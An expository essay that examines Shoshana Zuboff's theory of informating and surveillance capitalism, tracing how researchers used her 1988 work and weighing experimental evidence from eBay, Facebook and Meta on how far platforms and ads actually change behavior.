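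The Los Angeles Times predicted opposition from people who would see critical thinking among employees as a danger to the corporate hierarchy, "if not to the class system itself". Zuboff would agree, since this is her dilemma of authority. Her account of how this opposition would be overcome is weaker. Competition could overcome it only if firms that merely automate did worse than firms that teach their employees, and she has no evidence that they generally do. The historian Kenneth Lipartito, in *Surveillance Capitalism* (2021), finds a similar gap in her later work, where she assumes that people's drive for individuality must produce businesses that support it. He notes that competition can select for useful practices only under strict conditions.

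Wilpert found the book short on practical advice and thought Americans might look to Western Europe, where almost all countries had laws requiring companies to bring employee representatives into negotiations, including those over new technology. He acknowledged that Zuboff wanted organized efforts to define workers' rights in computerized workplaces and observed that the idea had little support in the United States.

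Zuboff wrote about unions at some length in 1981. At Volvo's plant in Kalmar, Sweden, a computer flashed a red light when it detected a quality problem, and workers demanded a human foreman they could argue with instead. Employees of the Bell telephone system held a Job Pressures Day to protest computer monitoring, and their union won joint committees with management to discuss new technology. Zuboff predicted that unions would have to write the old informal bargains into contracts, and thought that monitoring might speed the unionization of office workers. Eleven years later, Kling and Dunlop (1992) surveyed the research in *Key Controversies About Computerization and White Collar Worklife* and still found white-collar workers "relatively un-unionized" and professionals particularly hostile to unions.

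Zuboff has a weaker answer on ownership. An operator may have good training and full access to the data, but somebody higher up can still take both away. Contracts or statutes might prevent that, but her 1988 remedy relies mainly on managers' commitment.

Some of her language also invites the charge of technological determinism, the view that technology itself decides how people live and work. She calls informating "autonomous", and Wilpert understood her to mean that managers could slow it down but that it would eventually blur the line between them and their workers. Her best reply is that technology "cannot shoulder the entire burden of strategic change". On her website, she likewise says that technology has intrinsic qualities that make some experiences possible and rule others out, but that the outcome depends on people's choices and on political and economic interests. In *Surveillance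 Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), she goes further and gives economics primacy over technology. These replies show that she does not think computers settle everything, but she still predicts that shared information tends to wear down hierarchy, and later evidence can count for or against that prediction.

### How researchers used the theory

While studying how organizations use information systems effectively, Burton-Jones found his research question, and an answer to it, on page 70 of Zuboff's book. He wondered why that answer had not reached the literature he had been reading, and set out to find out what other researchers had done with her theory.

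Burton-Jones first had to establish what the theory was, since Zuboff spreads it over more than 400 pages and never presents it as a model. He hired two research assistants from a graduate program in sociology and anthropology. Over six months they worked separately through the book, chapter by chapter, and labeled the idea in each relevant phrase or sentence. They covered her fieldwork and her conclusions from it, but not her accounts of earlier writers such as Taylor. They met with Burton-Jones every week to resolve differences in their labels.

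The assistants then turned the labels into causal loop diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what, including effects that feed back into their causes. Burton-Jones chose this form because so many of Zuboff's explanations are circular. The group produced an overall diagram with 10 concepts and 11 relationships and a detailed one with 19 concepts and 31 relationships, and supported each item with quotations. A third coder checked everything and asked for minor changes, and a fourth asked for none. Zuboff also saw a draft, and Burton-Jones says their exchange gave him no reason to think his reading was problematic, though she might have given a different one.

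All this checking makes it likely that the diagrams match the book, but it doesn't test whether the book is right about the world. That would be hard to test, because several arrows in the detailed diagram stand for effects that could be positive or negative. Anxious workers may concentrate harder or stop trying, and more skill may make people less anxious or more so. Burton-Jones points out that the theory can't be used to predict which will happen in a given case. The effects may really vary this way, but then no single result could prove those parts of the theory wrong.

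For the second half of the study, he searched nine leading information systems journals for articles that cited the book between 1988 and 2011, starting later where a journal had no electronic copies of early issues. He found 186 of the book's roughly 5,530 citations in all fields. Two business students who had read the book sorted the articles into 153 cursory ones, which mentioned a very general idea or very few ideas, and 33 detailed ones. They also matched the citations to the diagrams. They agreed on about 80 percent of codes before discussing the rest, and another assistant audited 30 percent of the articles.

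Informating appeared in 47 percent of the articles and automation in 23 percent, but only 2 percent mentioned Zuboff's claim that automation makes informating possible. On average, researchers referred to her concepts twice as often as to the relationships between them. Similarly, 41 percent of the detailed articles discussed managers' use of technology for enforcement, often in terms of the panopticon, but only 9 percent discussed the feeling of vulnerability that, in her theory, drives managers to use technology this way.

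Only one article criticized the theory, and none tested it. In that article, published in 1991, Wanda Orlikowski wrote that Zuboff did not acknowledge how easily informating could increase control, but conceded in a footnote that many of Zuboff's cases showed this. In 1999 Daniel Robey and Marie-Claude Boudreau criticized researchers for citing the book as evidence of informating's benefits. They argued that its findings better supported the view that self-interested managers frustrate those benefits.

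A few researchers extended Zuboff's ideas. Rajiv Kohli and William Kettinger, for example, studied a hospital whose managers lacked the standing to direct physicians and so passed performance data to them through messengers the physicians accepted.

Burton-Jones suggests that Zuboff's work was neglected because she did not take it much further herself, quantitative researchers had no model they could recognize, and the book is long. However, his count covers only the top journals of one discipline, and he allows that others may have studied the same questions without citing her. Most of the useful evidence on her predictions does come from people who were not trying to test them.

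### What later research found about computers and skill

When Zuboff's book appeared, sociologists were already arguing over whether computers were deskilling work. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticized Braverman's thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds, and used the computerization of clerical work to point out weaknesses in the methods of Braverman's followers. Kling and Dunlop collect complaints from other critics, who said that Braverman treated workers as passive and ignored managers who raise productivity through responsibility, pay and morale. The complaint about passive workers largely does not apply to Zuboff, because the workers she describes fake entries, alter data and plot to bring the system down.

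Kling and Dunlop also explain why gains and losses are hard to add up. If a law firm gave its routine documents to secretaries, the work would bore a lawyer but might fascinate someone who used to type letters. They thought that spreadsheets had mostly opened up new work for professionals, while fast-food chains had put cheeseburger buttons on their cash registers so that they could hire clerks with little arithmetic. This agrees with Zuboff's claim that computers can either add to skill or remove it, but almost any mixture of results would.

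In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and assist them in analysis and in dealing with others. Using a US government catalog of what occupations involve, they found that analytic and interactive tasks had become more common, while routine mental and manual tasks had declined. Investment in computers explained much of when the change happened and which industries it affected. In 2006 Alexandra Spitz-Oener reported a similar shift within occupations in Germany, so the change did not come only from routine jobs disappearing.

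These results support Zuboff's expectation that computerized work would, on the whole, require more reasoning. They provide little evidence about her remedy, because a job can require more analysis without giving the worker more authority. They also don't show that the people who lost routine work were the ones who learned to do the analysis.

Zuboff was also right that industrial work was coming to depend less on the body. *New Tasks in Old Jobs*, an overview of 20 European case studies of occupations such as car assembly and meat processing, found that automation was generally making physical tasks less important. Skill did not always decline as well. Researchers who visited three British paper mills in 1984 found that maintenance workers' skills had increased rapidly, which a study of machine operators alone would miss. Antonazzo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Smart manufacturing and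 tasks automation in the steel industry* that jobs labeled "routine" may include tasks that new technology cannot fully take over, and that automated processes still need people to supervise them and step in.

Orlikowski's study of a large computer-consulting firm, which Kling and Dunlop describe, supports Zuboff's claim that organizations would fail to teach the new skills. The firm introduced software that made its consultants design systems in a fixed sequence. It spent less on training new recruits than it had on earlier ones, and could bill their work at higher multiples. The younger consultants liked the software and didn't realize that their jobs now required less skill. Some of the more experienced consultants worked around its restrictions when short of time, and their managers disapproved. Only these experienced consultants behaved as the control loop predicts. The recruits had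 never had the skill or the discretion, so they had no loss to resent. A firm in this position might see no resistance at all while its employees' abilities declined with each intake.

The evidence on surveillance is more mixed. In a 1991 article that Kling and Dunlop praise for its care, Attewell compared five theories of workplace monitoring. He concluded that managers had, in principle, tremendous incentives to monitor their subordinates, but that practical conditions weighed against using computers to do so in the vast majority of workplaces. He argued that much depends on costs. A manager whose group invests millions of dollars will worry about the quality of its decisions, while a manager whose main expense is wages, and whose staff can do little damage through mistakes, may want to get more work out of them. This could explain, without reference to managers' insecurity, why Zuboff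 found such heavy monitoring in some offices. However, Attewell was writing about the computers and prices of his time, and cheaper monitoring would change the calculation.

Close monitoring did not produce perfect obedience. Bain and Taylor (2000), in *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?*, used evidence from a telecommunications call center to dispute other scholars' claim that such monitoring had "rendered perfect" the power of supervisors. Zuboff never thought it would, since in her account surveillance provokes resistance. Their criticism applies better to readers who adopted her idea of the panopticon but overlooked the foremen she described altering the data.

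Zuboff's prediction that information would erode hierarchy has held up worst. In *The Transformation of Work Revisited*, Vallas and Beck studied American factory workers when new technology arrived together with new management practices. They found a trend toward standardization, with discretion moving away from craft workers, where many theorists had expected more flexible work and looser supervision. Offices were also slow to relax control. Zuboff had suggested in 1981 that people who worked through terminals might not need to gather in one place, but in 1992 Kling and Dunlop knew of no large firm that had sent a large fraction of its full-time staff home to work. They thought many managers were afraid of losing control.

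Jannis Kallinikos, a scholar of information systems, reached a similar verdict in an essay for the book's twentieth anniversary, which Shoshana Zuboff's website quotes at length. He admires the book and thinks its questions have become more urgent. He also finds that time has "to some degree" supported its gloomier predictions, because powerful groups have largely used information technology to serve their own interests.

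## How commercial prediction is said to weaken self-direction, 2002 to 2019

By the time Kallinikos wrote his essay, Zuboff had turned from employees to consumers. In *The Support Economy* (2002), she hoped that companies would use digital technology to serve individual needs. In a 2019 interview with the Harvard Gazette, *High tech is watching you*, she recalls that the early signs were poor, because the people building the first online businesses seemed more interested in attracting viewers for advertising and in tracking cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning visitor. By 2007, she says, she understood that this was a new kind of capitalism.

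Zuboff worked out the theory in essays. A 2013 piece covered the history of her idea of computer mediation, and *Big other* (2015) extended the idea from the workplace to all of society. About three billion people now did much of their daily business through computers, so the questions she had once asked about mills applied to nearly everyone: who gets to learn from the data, who decides that, and what happens when authority fails. In *The Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism* (2016), Zuboff explained to readers of a German newspaper how Google made its money and promised a book called *Master or Slave*, which came out in 2019 as *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

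### What she kept from 1988 and what she dropped

Zuboff's concept of informating carried over almost unchanged from her earlier work. Workplace systems in the 1980s already recorded phone calls, keystrokes and bathroom breaks along with the flow of production. *Big other* is largely a commentary on two articles by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who observed that a computer handling a transaction also creates a record of it. Zuboff recognized this as her own earlier point, now applied to an entire economy. Two articles are a narrow basis for conclusions about what Google does, especially since Zuboff acknowledges that Varian did not manage any of its business. Her later work adds interviews, patents and a former executive's memoir.

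The division of learning changed more. At Tiger Creek, operators and managers could see the same cost figures but disagreed over who should act on them. In passages of the 2019 book collected in *The Reality Business* (2020), Zuboff describes two "texts". People write and read the first, which is everything they post, search for and send. Companies compile the second, the "shadow text", by watching people use the first, and keep it to themselves. In 1988, her remedy was equal access to data. She thinks it would achieve much less here, because people who obtained their own files would still lack the computers and data scientists to make sense of them.

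She also dropped the hopeful outcome, at least in its 1988 form, which relied on managers with vision. In the Gazette interview she relies instead on public outrage, new laws, and an alliance of companies that would offer people an alternative.

Skill nearly disappears from the argument, seemingly because Zuboff now takes it for granted. In *Big other*, she writes that learning from information on a screen is "what most of us do now as work", though her own fieldwork had found this to be rare. The stock-transfer clerks she described in 1988 had screens full of information and no use for it, and she gives no evidence that most office workers now learn from what is on theirs.

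Zuboff returned to capability at one point, telling the Harvard Gazette that people without autonomy in thought and action have little capacity for the moral judgment and critical thinking that democracy needs. This reverses the order of events in her 1981 account, where people could not challenge the system because they no longer understood the calculations. In the later account, people first lose control over their own conduct, which then weakens their judgment. Supporting this claim about ability would take a test of people's judgment, which she does not offer.

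### From search logs to markets in behavior

Suppose a runner types "knee pain after running" into Google, misspells a word, and clicks on the third result. Google logs the query, the misspelling and the click. In her 2019 article on collective action, Zuboff writes that the company's staff at first treated such logs as waste and did not store them carefully. Then they found that the logs could improve the search engine. If most people with sore knees choose the third result, it probably belongs at the top. The next runner gets a better answer, and everything of value in the data goes back to the people who supplied it. Zuboff calls this the *behavioral value reinvestment cycle*, and it produced an excellent search engine that made no money.

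After the dot-com crash of 2001, investors pressed Google to make money. Until then, advertisers had chosen which search pages showed their ads. Google's staff now used its search logs to match ads to searches, which turned the logs into *behavioral surplus*, data about users beyond what a company needs to provide or improve its service. A runner's click is surplus if it helps sell knee braces, although the same click may also improve the search results. "Surplus" therefore describes a use of data more than a type of data, and an outsider could not tell from the record alone whether a company needed it for the service.

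From this material, Google's programs calculate how likely the runner is to click on an ad for a knee brace. Zuboff calls such calculations *prediction products*. In 2015 she described how Google sold them through an automated auction, which assigned advertisers to eleven sponsored links on a results page. She calls the auction a *behavioral futures market*. The name is partly figurative, since the brace maker buys a chance to show an ad, not a contract on what the runner will do. Google's customer in this exchange is the brace maker, not the runner. Zuboff sees users as the source of the raw material, and so rejects the popular saying that users of a free service are the product. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

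Other industries wanted to copy this. In the 2016 essay, Zuboff quotes the head of Allstate, an American insurer, who wondered aloud whether his company could sell the data it gathered from drivers. The head of Under Armour, a sportswear company, compared its wearable devices with ads that follow people around the internet, except that the devices would track what people actually did. Both men were describing plans, so their remarks are better evidence of what companies hoped to do than of what they had done.

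Zuboff thinks competition pushes companies through three stages. More data improves predictions, so at first they collect as much as possible. More varied data helps further, so they begin recording what people do away from the screen, and what their voices and faces reveal about their moods. Amazon, for example, agreed to put its voice-controlled speakers in nearly 5,000 rooms of a Las Vegas hotel. Finally, companies discover that the surest way to predict behavior is to intervene to shape it. Zuboff calls the resulting gain in accuracy *economies of action*. A company that expects the runner to buy new shoes this weekend can make the forecast more reliable by sending a well-timed offer.

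### Tuning, herding and conditioning

Engineers and data scientists told Zuboff about three ways of intervening. One of them, *tuning*, relies on small cues delivered at the right time and place. *The Language of Shoshana Zuboff*, a University of Southern Queensland glossary of her terms, relates it to nudging. Zuboff's example is a BUY button that appears on a runner's phone just as endorphins rise at the end of a run.

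*Herding* means controlling a person's surroundings so that alternatives disappear. Varian suggested that when a borrower stops making car payments, the lender could instruct the car not to start. One of Zuboff's interviewees said of this kind of work that the engineers write the music, "and then we let the music make them dance".

*Conditioning* uses rewards and punishments to build a habit, the method Skinner studied in the laboratory. The chief data scientist of a company that made learning software for students told Zuboff that the company identified good and bad behavior among its users and looked for ways to reward the good and punish the bad. The company also tested how profitable its cues were.

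These methods threaten autonomy in different ways. The runner may never suspect that anyone timed the button, while a borrower whose car won't start knows what has happened and who did it. The borrower has lost an option, which matters on the relational account of autonomy, but nobody has steered the borrower covertly. Varian liked the arrangement because he thought better monitoring allowed some transactions that were impossible before, and a person whom lenders would otherwise turn away might prefer a car with a remote lock to no car.

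The interviews show that people in the industry thought of their work as changing behavior, but they are less useful for judging how well it succeeded. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told Zuboff that "even if it's just five percent" who do something they otherwise would not have done, those customers have lost some self-control. His figure was hypothetical. Zuboff also identifies the source of one quotation inconsistently. In the 2016 essay, the data scientist at the education company says that the goal is "to change people's actual behavior at scale". In the 2019 article, Zuboff gives the same words to a software engineer who works on internet-connected devices. This may be only an editing slip, but readers cannot check because her interviewees are anonymous.

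### Facebook's experiments and Pokémon Go

Facebook provided the best measurements. More than 61 million American adults visited the site on November 2, 2010, the day of the congressional elections, and all of them "unwittingly took part in a massive experiment", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*. About 98 percent saw a message at the top of their news feed that encouraged them to vote and gave information about their friends. The researchers matched some 6 million users to public voting records and compared those who had seen the message with those who had not.

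The message raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, estimated that about 60,000 people voted because they saw it and another 280,000 because a friend saw it. The original report, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), found that nearly all of this spread was between close friends, who were more likely to know each other in person.

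Jones and colleagues also repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. Facebook showed most users both a banner reminding them to vote and stories in their feeds about friends who had voted. Other users saw only the banner or only the stories, and 1 percent were assigned to see neither. Among the 15 million users whom the researchers could match to voting records in 13 states, turnout was 74.08 percent for those assigned to both messages and 73.91 percent for those assigned to neither, a difference small enough to have arisen by chance. When the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimated effect was 0.24 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

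To estimate the number of extra voters, the researchers multiplied 0.0024 by the 14.5 million matched users who were assigned to both messages. They then divided by 0.4, because their records covered about 40 percent of the country's registered voters. The result was about 90,000. Each close friend assigned to see the banner also raised a person's chance of voting by 0.1 percentage points, which added about 180,000 voters. The totals are probably too low, since they leave out any effect on people the researchers could not match.

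An effect of this size leaves nearly everyone doing what they would have done anyway, although it could decide a close election. The banner also probably did not undermine anybody's self-direction. It was in plain view and reminded people that it was Election Day, whereas Zuboff, in an essay for Nesta, a British foundation, lists voting "in response to subliminal cues in your Facebook feed" among the behaviors that companies shape. Users did not know that Facebook had withheld the banner from others to measure its effect. But many of those it brought to the polls would probably accept the reminder after learning how it worked, and so would pass Christman's test for manipulated desires.

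In the second experiment, which was covert, researchers from Facebook and two universities reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 randomly selected users for one week (Segelken and Shackford, 2014). When a user loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind had at least a 10 percent chance of being left out. People who saw fewer positive posts then used more negative words in their own updates, and people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words.

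Showing people fewer positive posts lowered the share of positive words in their own updates by only about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. Zuboff quotes the researchers' conclusion that users had come to feel the same emotions without being aware of it. But the researchers measured word choice, and a person who reads several sad posts may hold back a cheerful one out of tact. The secrecy troubled people more than the size of the effect. The journal that published the study later added an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which noted questions about informed consent and the opportunity to opt out.

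No advertiser paid for the results of either Facebook experiment, and the company sold no forecasts of who would vote or feel sad. Zuboff treats the experiments as research that Facebook expected to profit from eventually. Her example with paying customers is Pokémon Go, developed by Niantic Labs, a game company that began inside Google. Restaurants and shops that sponsored locations in the game were buying visits from people who had gone out to play.

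In her 2019 article, Zuboff does not report how many Pokémon Go players went to the sponsored places or what they spent there. Some players would have eaten at a sponsored restaurant anyway, so a researcher measuring the game's effect on behavior could compare the change in visits after the restaurant paid with the change over the same period at similar restaurants that never paid. Pokémon Go therefore shows that there was a market, but the measured effects come from the Facebook studies, which did not involve one.

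### The right to the future tense

Zuboff also makes a philosophical objection in the eleventh chapter of the 2019 book. The chapter opens with her at her desk at dawn, writing the book. Neil's *"The right to the future tense" by Shoshana Zuboff* includes part of this opening. Friends who see the piles of paper seem to pity her, but she has never felt more free. She has promised to finish the book, and it will exist only if she imagines that future and then keeps her promise.

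Zuboff bases this argument on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who called the will an "organ for the future", as memory is the organ for the past. Arendt thought that people could not control the future but could make promises, which she described as "islands of predictability" in an ocean of uncertainty. The alternative, in her view, was to seek security by dominating themselves and ruling over others.

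Zuboff does not set her argument out in steps, but it can be reconstructed as follows.

1. People make a future their own by imagining it, committing themselves to it and carrying out the commitment.
2. They can do this only while the future is open, so that what happens depends on what they decide.
3. Companies that sell predictions of behavior earn more as the predictions become more certain. *(Needs evidence.)*
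4. These companies therefore intervene in behavior, usually without people noticing, and succeed well enough to settle matters that people would otherwise have decided for themselves. *(Needs evidence.)*
5. A capacity this basic should become a formal right once something systematically threatens it.

She concludes that the practice violates a *right to the future tense*, a person's claim to imagine, intend and make their own future.

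Predicting an action is different from deciding it. A husband may know that his wife will order coffee, and she is no less free when she does. Zuboff made herself more predictable to her publisher by promising a manuscript. She also quotes Arendt's statement that the future remains uncertain however probable a prediction becomes. So Zuboff's complaint has to be about interference. She is less convincing when she writes as if certainty were the harm. For instance, she warns that people who give up uncertainty get "the blankness of perpetual compliance with someone else's plan", but the problem there is that the plan is someone else's.

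Her account of the profit motive is also incomplete, because a company paid only for accuracy could do well by correctly predicting that the runner will not buy shoes. Companies have a reason to interfere because advertisers want sales, as they did long before search logs existed. Zuboff accepts that advertisers have always tried to influence customers, but she argues that an automated system can now watch and influence people continuously and with unprecedented effectiveness. The evidence for continuous watching is much better than the evidence for effectiveness, which her critics dispute.

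Her examples also differ in scale. Her example of willing is a project that took years, while her examples of steering are purchases of lunch, running shoes or pimple cream. Someone can be steered in such purchases every day and still write a book. To connect steering with willing, she would need evidence that many small diversions add up to a different life, or that they leave people less able to commit themselves to anything.

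Her example of the car that won't start comes closer to connecting them, because it concerns a promise. For Arendt, living among equals means accepting that people are free to break their word. Zuboff calls Varian's arrangement an "un-contract" because a machine enforces the terms and the parties no longer have to trust each other. The borrower can still decide not to pay, and a lender could always repossess a car. But repossession used to involve people, and a borrower who had lost a job might have persuaded one of them to wait.

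Zuboff draws on the American philosopher John Searle to explain how a capacity becomes a right. People could always speak, but "freedom of speech" became a formal right only when political life had grown complex enough to endanger it. Nobody has declared a right to breathe, because nobody has threatened breathing. This explains why people would need a right to the future tense now when they did not need one earlier. But if companies can change behavior only slightly, then by Searle's test people may not need the new right yet, however much they value making their own plans.

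Varian would object that people agree to the exchange. He thought they willingly gave up privacy for things they wanted, such as a mortgage or a digital assistant. Zuboff answers that people can hardly refuse services they need for work, school and health care. She also cites surveys, including one from 2015 in which 91 percent of respondents disagreed that a discount was a fair trade for companies collecting information "without my knowing", and 55 percent disagreed that improved services were a fair exchange. Yet in *Big other* she also cites a Pew Research Center report in which 55 percent were willing to share some information to use online services free. People seem to object to secrecy more than to the trade itself, which supports her emphasis on awareness better than it supports her claim that the whole bargain is illegitimate.

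### The right to sanctuary

Zuboff claims a second right, the *right to sanctuary*, which is a person's claim to a place where no one intrudes. In the first chapter of her 2019 book, she approaches it through the "Aware Home", which computer scientists and engineers at Georgia Tech designed in 2000. Its sensors would follow the occupants and track their medical conditions. The designers assumed that this knowledge would belong to the people who lived there. All of it was to stay on small computers that the occupants wore, in a closed loop that nobody else could enter.

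Eighteen years later, the Nest thermostat also used sensors to learn a household's habits, but it sent what it learned to Google's servers. The two technologies were similar enough to support Zuboff's view that sensors do not determine who owns the data. But the Aware Home was a research project that never had to earn money, so it does not show that a company could have sold such a house at a profit.

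In 1988 Zuboff thought the panopticon was a good image for the monitored office. By 2015 she found it too mild, because a worker could conform at the office and stop at home. When the thermostat, the phone and the car all keep records, people may have nowhere to stop conforming. Her two rights, to sanctuary and to the future tense, fit together if people need unobserved time to work out what they want before committing to it.

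The right to sanctuary is easier to defend than the right to the future tense because it does not depend on how well companies can steer people. A stranger who listens at a bedroom door has intruded even if nothing he hears helps him change what the couple does next. Nest's terms of service are enough to show that data left the house, but it is harder to establish whether the owner really agreed to that.

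### Instrumentarian and totalitarian power

Zuboff uses the term *instrumentarian power* for power that shapes behavior through digital systems, without violence and regardless of what people believe. She calls the network of devices through which it works "Big Other". She thinks critics' frequent comparison of technology companies to Big Brother, the dictator in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, misleads people about what to look for.

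Zuboff describes totalitarian rulers as beginning with a political project. They used terror and wanted to possess each person "from the inside out", so a subject who obeyed without believing was still a danger. Companies with instrumentarian power begin with a market and have no doctrine to teach. A company that wants the runner to buy shoes does not care what the runner thinks of the brand, as long as the runner buys them. Zuboff calls this attitude *radical indifference* and traces it to Skinner's school of psychology, which studied what people did and left out what it meant to them.

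Zuboff argues that this indifference gives people less warning than totalitarian rule does, though it might seem to leave them more freedom because nobody punishes them for their opinions. People who fear the police know that they are under pressure, and can comply in public while disagreeing in private. When people are influenced without being asked to agree, they have no occasion to refuse. Her own examples fit this contrast less neatly, since a political campaign that targets voters through Facebook does care what they believe, at least until the election.

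In *Big other*, Zuboff takes the idea further. Workers under the panopticon chose to conform, so they still knew what they would have preferred to do. She predicts that under Big Other, automatic responses will replace even this choice. She quotes Arendt, who worried less that behaviorist theories were mistaken than that they "could become true". This is hard to refute as a warning, but Zuboff's own evidence counts against it as a description of people in 2015. The same article cites a *Financial Times* survey in which Europeans and Americans reported substantially changing their online behavior to protect their privacy.

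## Whether platforms can steer people: Zuboff's critics and her replies

Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital rights campaigner, shares Zuboff's alarm about large technology companies but thinks she is wrong about the source of their power. He replied to her book with a short one, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, and summarized it in a thread that Boing Boing (2020) republished. He does not believe that the companies used their data to build "a mind-control ray to sell us fidget spinners", and says the idea gives them far too much credit. A company that sells advertising has an incentive to boast that it can change what people do, and Zuboff based much of her case on what such companies and their engineers say.

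Before Zuboff's book came out, Doctorow (2018) had offered a more modest account in *Zuck's Empire of Oily Rags*, which describes Facebook as a tool for finding people with uncommon traits. Very few people are about to buy a refrigerator in any given week, and a shop that can find them will sell more refrigerators without changing anyone's mind. A racist group can find likely recruits in the same way. Doctorow accepts that repeating a story for years can shift public opinion a little, especially among people who have long lived in hardship and are ready to blame their neighbors. But he points out that Goebbels and Mao did that without digital surveillance.

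Doctorow thinks the companies' real power comes from monopoly. If the dominant search engine gives a wrong answer, people will believe it because they seldom look anywhere else. When four or five companies control an industry, they can easily agree on the policies they want, and they have the money to get them. Lock-in, the technical and legal barriers that stop customers from leaving a product or altering it, also lets a company decide what people may do with things they own. Apple alone decides which apps run on an iPhone, so when the Chinese government ordered it to remove apps that protected users' privacy from the state, Apple could comply without persuading any users, and it did.

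Hafermalz (2021), in *Book Review*, explains that Zuboff thinks breaking up the companies would only produce more surveillance capitalists, because a small firm that sells predictions has the same reason to collect data as a large one. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a short response to Doctorow, writes that surveillance and monopoly each do harm of their own, and he sees no need to choose between them. That is sensible advice for a legislator, but it doesn't settle how well the companies can steer people.

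Ella Hafermalz, who studies technology in organizations, found this part of the 2019 book "vague and difficult to verify". She admired Zuboff's fieldwork in the mills, but Google would never have allowed such access, so Zuboff had to rely largely on patents, speeches and publicity. Hafermalz thinks the resulting account overstates what the technology can do. She also asks, half-jokingly, whether she really chose to review the book, since she got the opportunity through Twitter, searched for the book on Google and bought it from Amazon. Nobody can tell whether a platform has changed a person's behavior without knowing what that person would otherwise have done. Experiments can answer that, at least for groups of people.

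### What advertisers get for their money

In 2015, the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported on experiments in which eBay stopped buying search ads, Google's main product. eBay first dropped ads on searches that included its own name, and nearly everyone who would have clicked on the ad clicked on the free search result instead. It then switched off its other search ads in randomly chosen parts of the United States and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. These ads had brought in some new and occasional customers, but eBay had spent most of the money on regular customers who would have bought anyway, so on average the ads lost money.

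This result shows the difference between predicting behavior and changing it, which Zuboff tends to treat as the same thing. Google's auction favors ads that people are likely to click on, and a regular eBay customer who types "eBay" is very likely to click. Google can predict that click very accurately even though the ad has almost no effect on what the customer does.

Other advertising does work. Randall Lewis and David Reiley (2014) studied 1.6 million customers of a large American retailer. Yahoo randomly chose which of them to show the retailer's ads. The ads raised purchases by about 5 percent. Most of the extra sales took place in physical stores, and most came from people who never clicked on an ad.

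Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues came close to testing the value of behavioral surplus in a 2022 working paper on Meta, Facebook's parent company. Advertisers often let Meta use records of what people do on other websites to decide who sees an ad. The researchers compared ads that used these records with ads that did not. They estimated that a typical advertiser paid about $44 for each customer it would not otherwise have gained, and would pay about $60 without the records. So the data are valuable, as Zuboff says. The price depends partly on rival advertisers' bids, but $44 for one more customer does not suggest that Meta can make people buy things at will.

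Claims about mind control have relied most on targeting by personality. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues published an experiment with a British beauty retailer. They used the Facebook pages women had liked to guess whether each woman was extraverted or introverted, then showed her an ad written for one type or the other. Women whose ad matched their presumed personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy something as women whose ad didn't.

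That difference amounts to few purchases, because few people bought anything. The ads reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 women. If half of them saw a matching ad, the matching added about 80 purchases, or one for every 19,000 women who saw one. In *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, a 2020 review of Zuboff's book, the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski cites a higher estimate of one additional purchase for every 7,700 people targeted. That cannot be right for this campaign, because it would mean more purchases than the campaign produced. She also cites critics who doubt that the matching caused even this difference. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to ads, so age or some other trait might explain who bought, and one ad may have been better than the other.

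Political advertising has not proved more effective. During the 2020 US presidential campaign, Minali Aggarwal and colleagues took part in an $8.9 million test on 2 million voters in five closely contested states. For eight months, a progressive organization used social media to show a randomly chosen group ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. Average turnout did not change detectably. It rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump, though the estimated fall was no larger than its standard error.

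In a 2025 working paper, Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested the opposite change by removing political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the same election. The study included about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, feelings about the candidates, donations or turnout. Most of the presidential ads had gone to the parties' own supporters, often to ask for donations. That pattern is closer to Doctorow's account of finding people than to Zuboff's account of changing them.

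Advertising with small effects can still be worth paying for, since a shop makes money from a 5 percent rise in sales. But Zuboff's right to the future tense belongs to individuals. To violate it on a large scale, companies would have to change many people's decisions, and advertising changed few in these experiments.

### What feeds do

Ads are a small part of what people see online. Platforms also rank the posts in a feed, and most users don't know what the ranking has left out. In late 2020, academic researchers worked with Meta to change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part in an election study.

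Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and showed a randomly chosen part of the sample the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. After three months, these users did not differ significantly from the others in political polarization, political knowledge or other main attitudes. In a companion experiment with about 23,000 more Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

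The usual ranking did keep people on the site longer. The participants were already heavy users, and those who kept the ranking spent 73 percent more time on Facebook than the average American user, compared with 37 percent more for those who saw the newest posts first. Meta earns money from the time people spend looking at its feed, so it has more reason to influence this behavior than any other, and it seems to do so quite well. This is also a better example of economies of action than anything in the voting experiments. Whether it reduces people's autonomy depends on whether they would accept the extra hours if they knew how the ranking had produced them, which the researchers did not test.

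The political results come from three-month experiments on adults who had used these sites for years, so they cannot show what a decade of earlier exposure had done. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced untrustworthy news in people's feeds. The researchers may therefore have compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that filtered out more untrustworthy news than it normally does.

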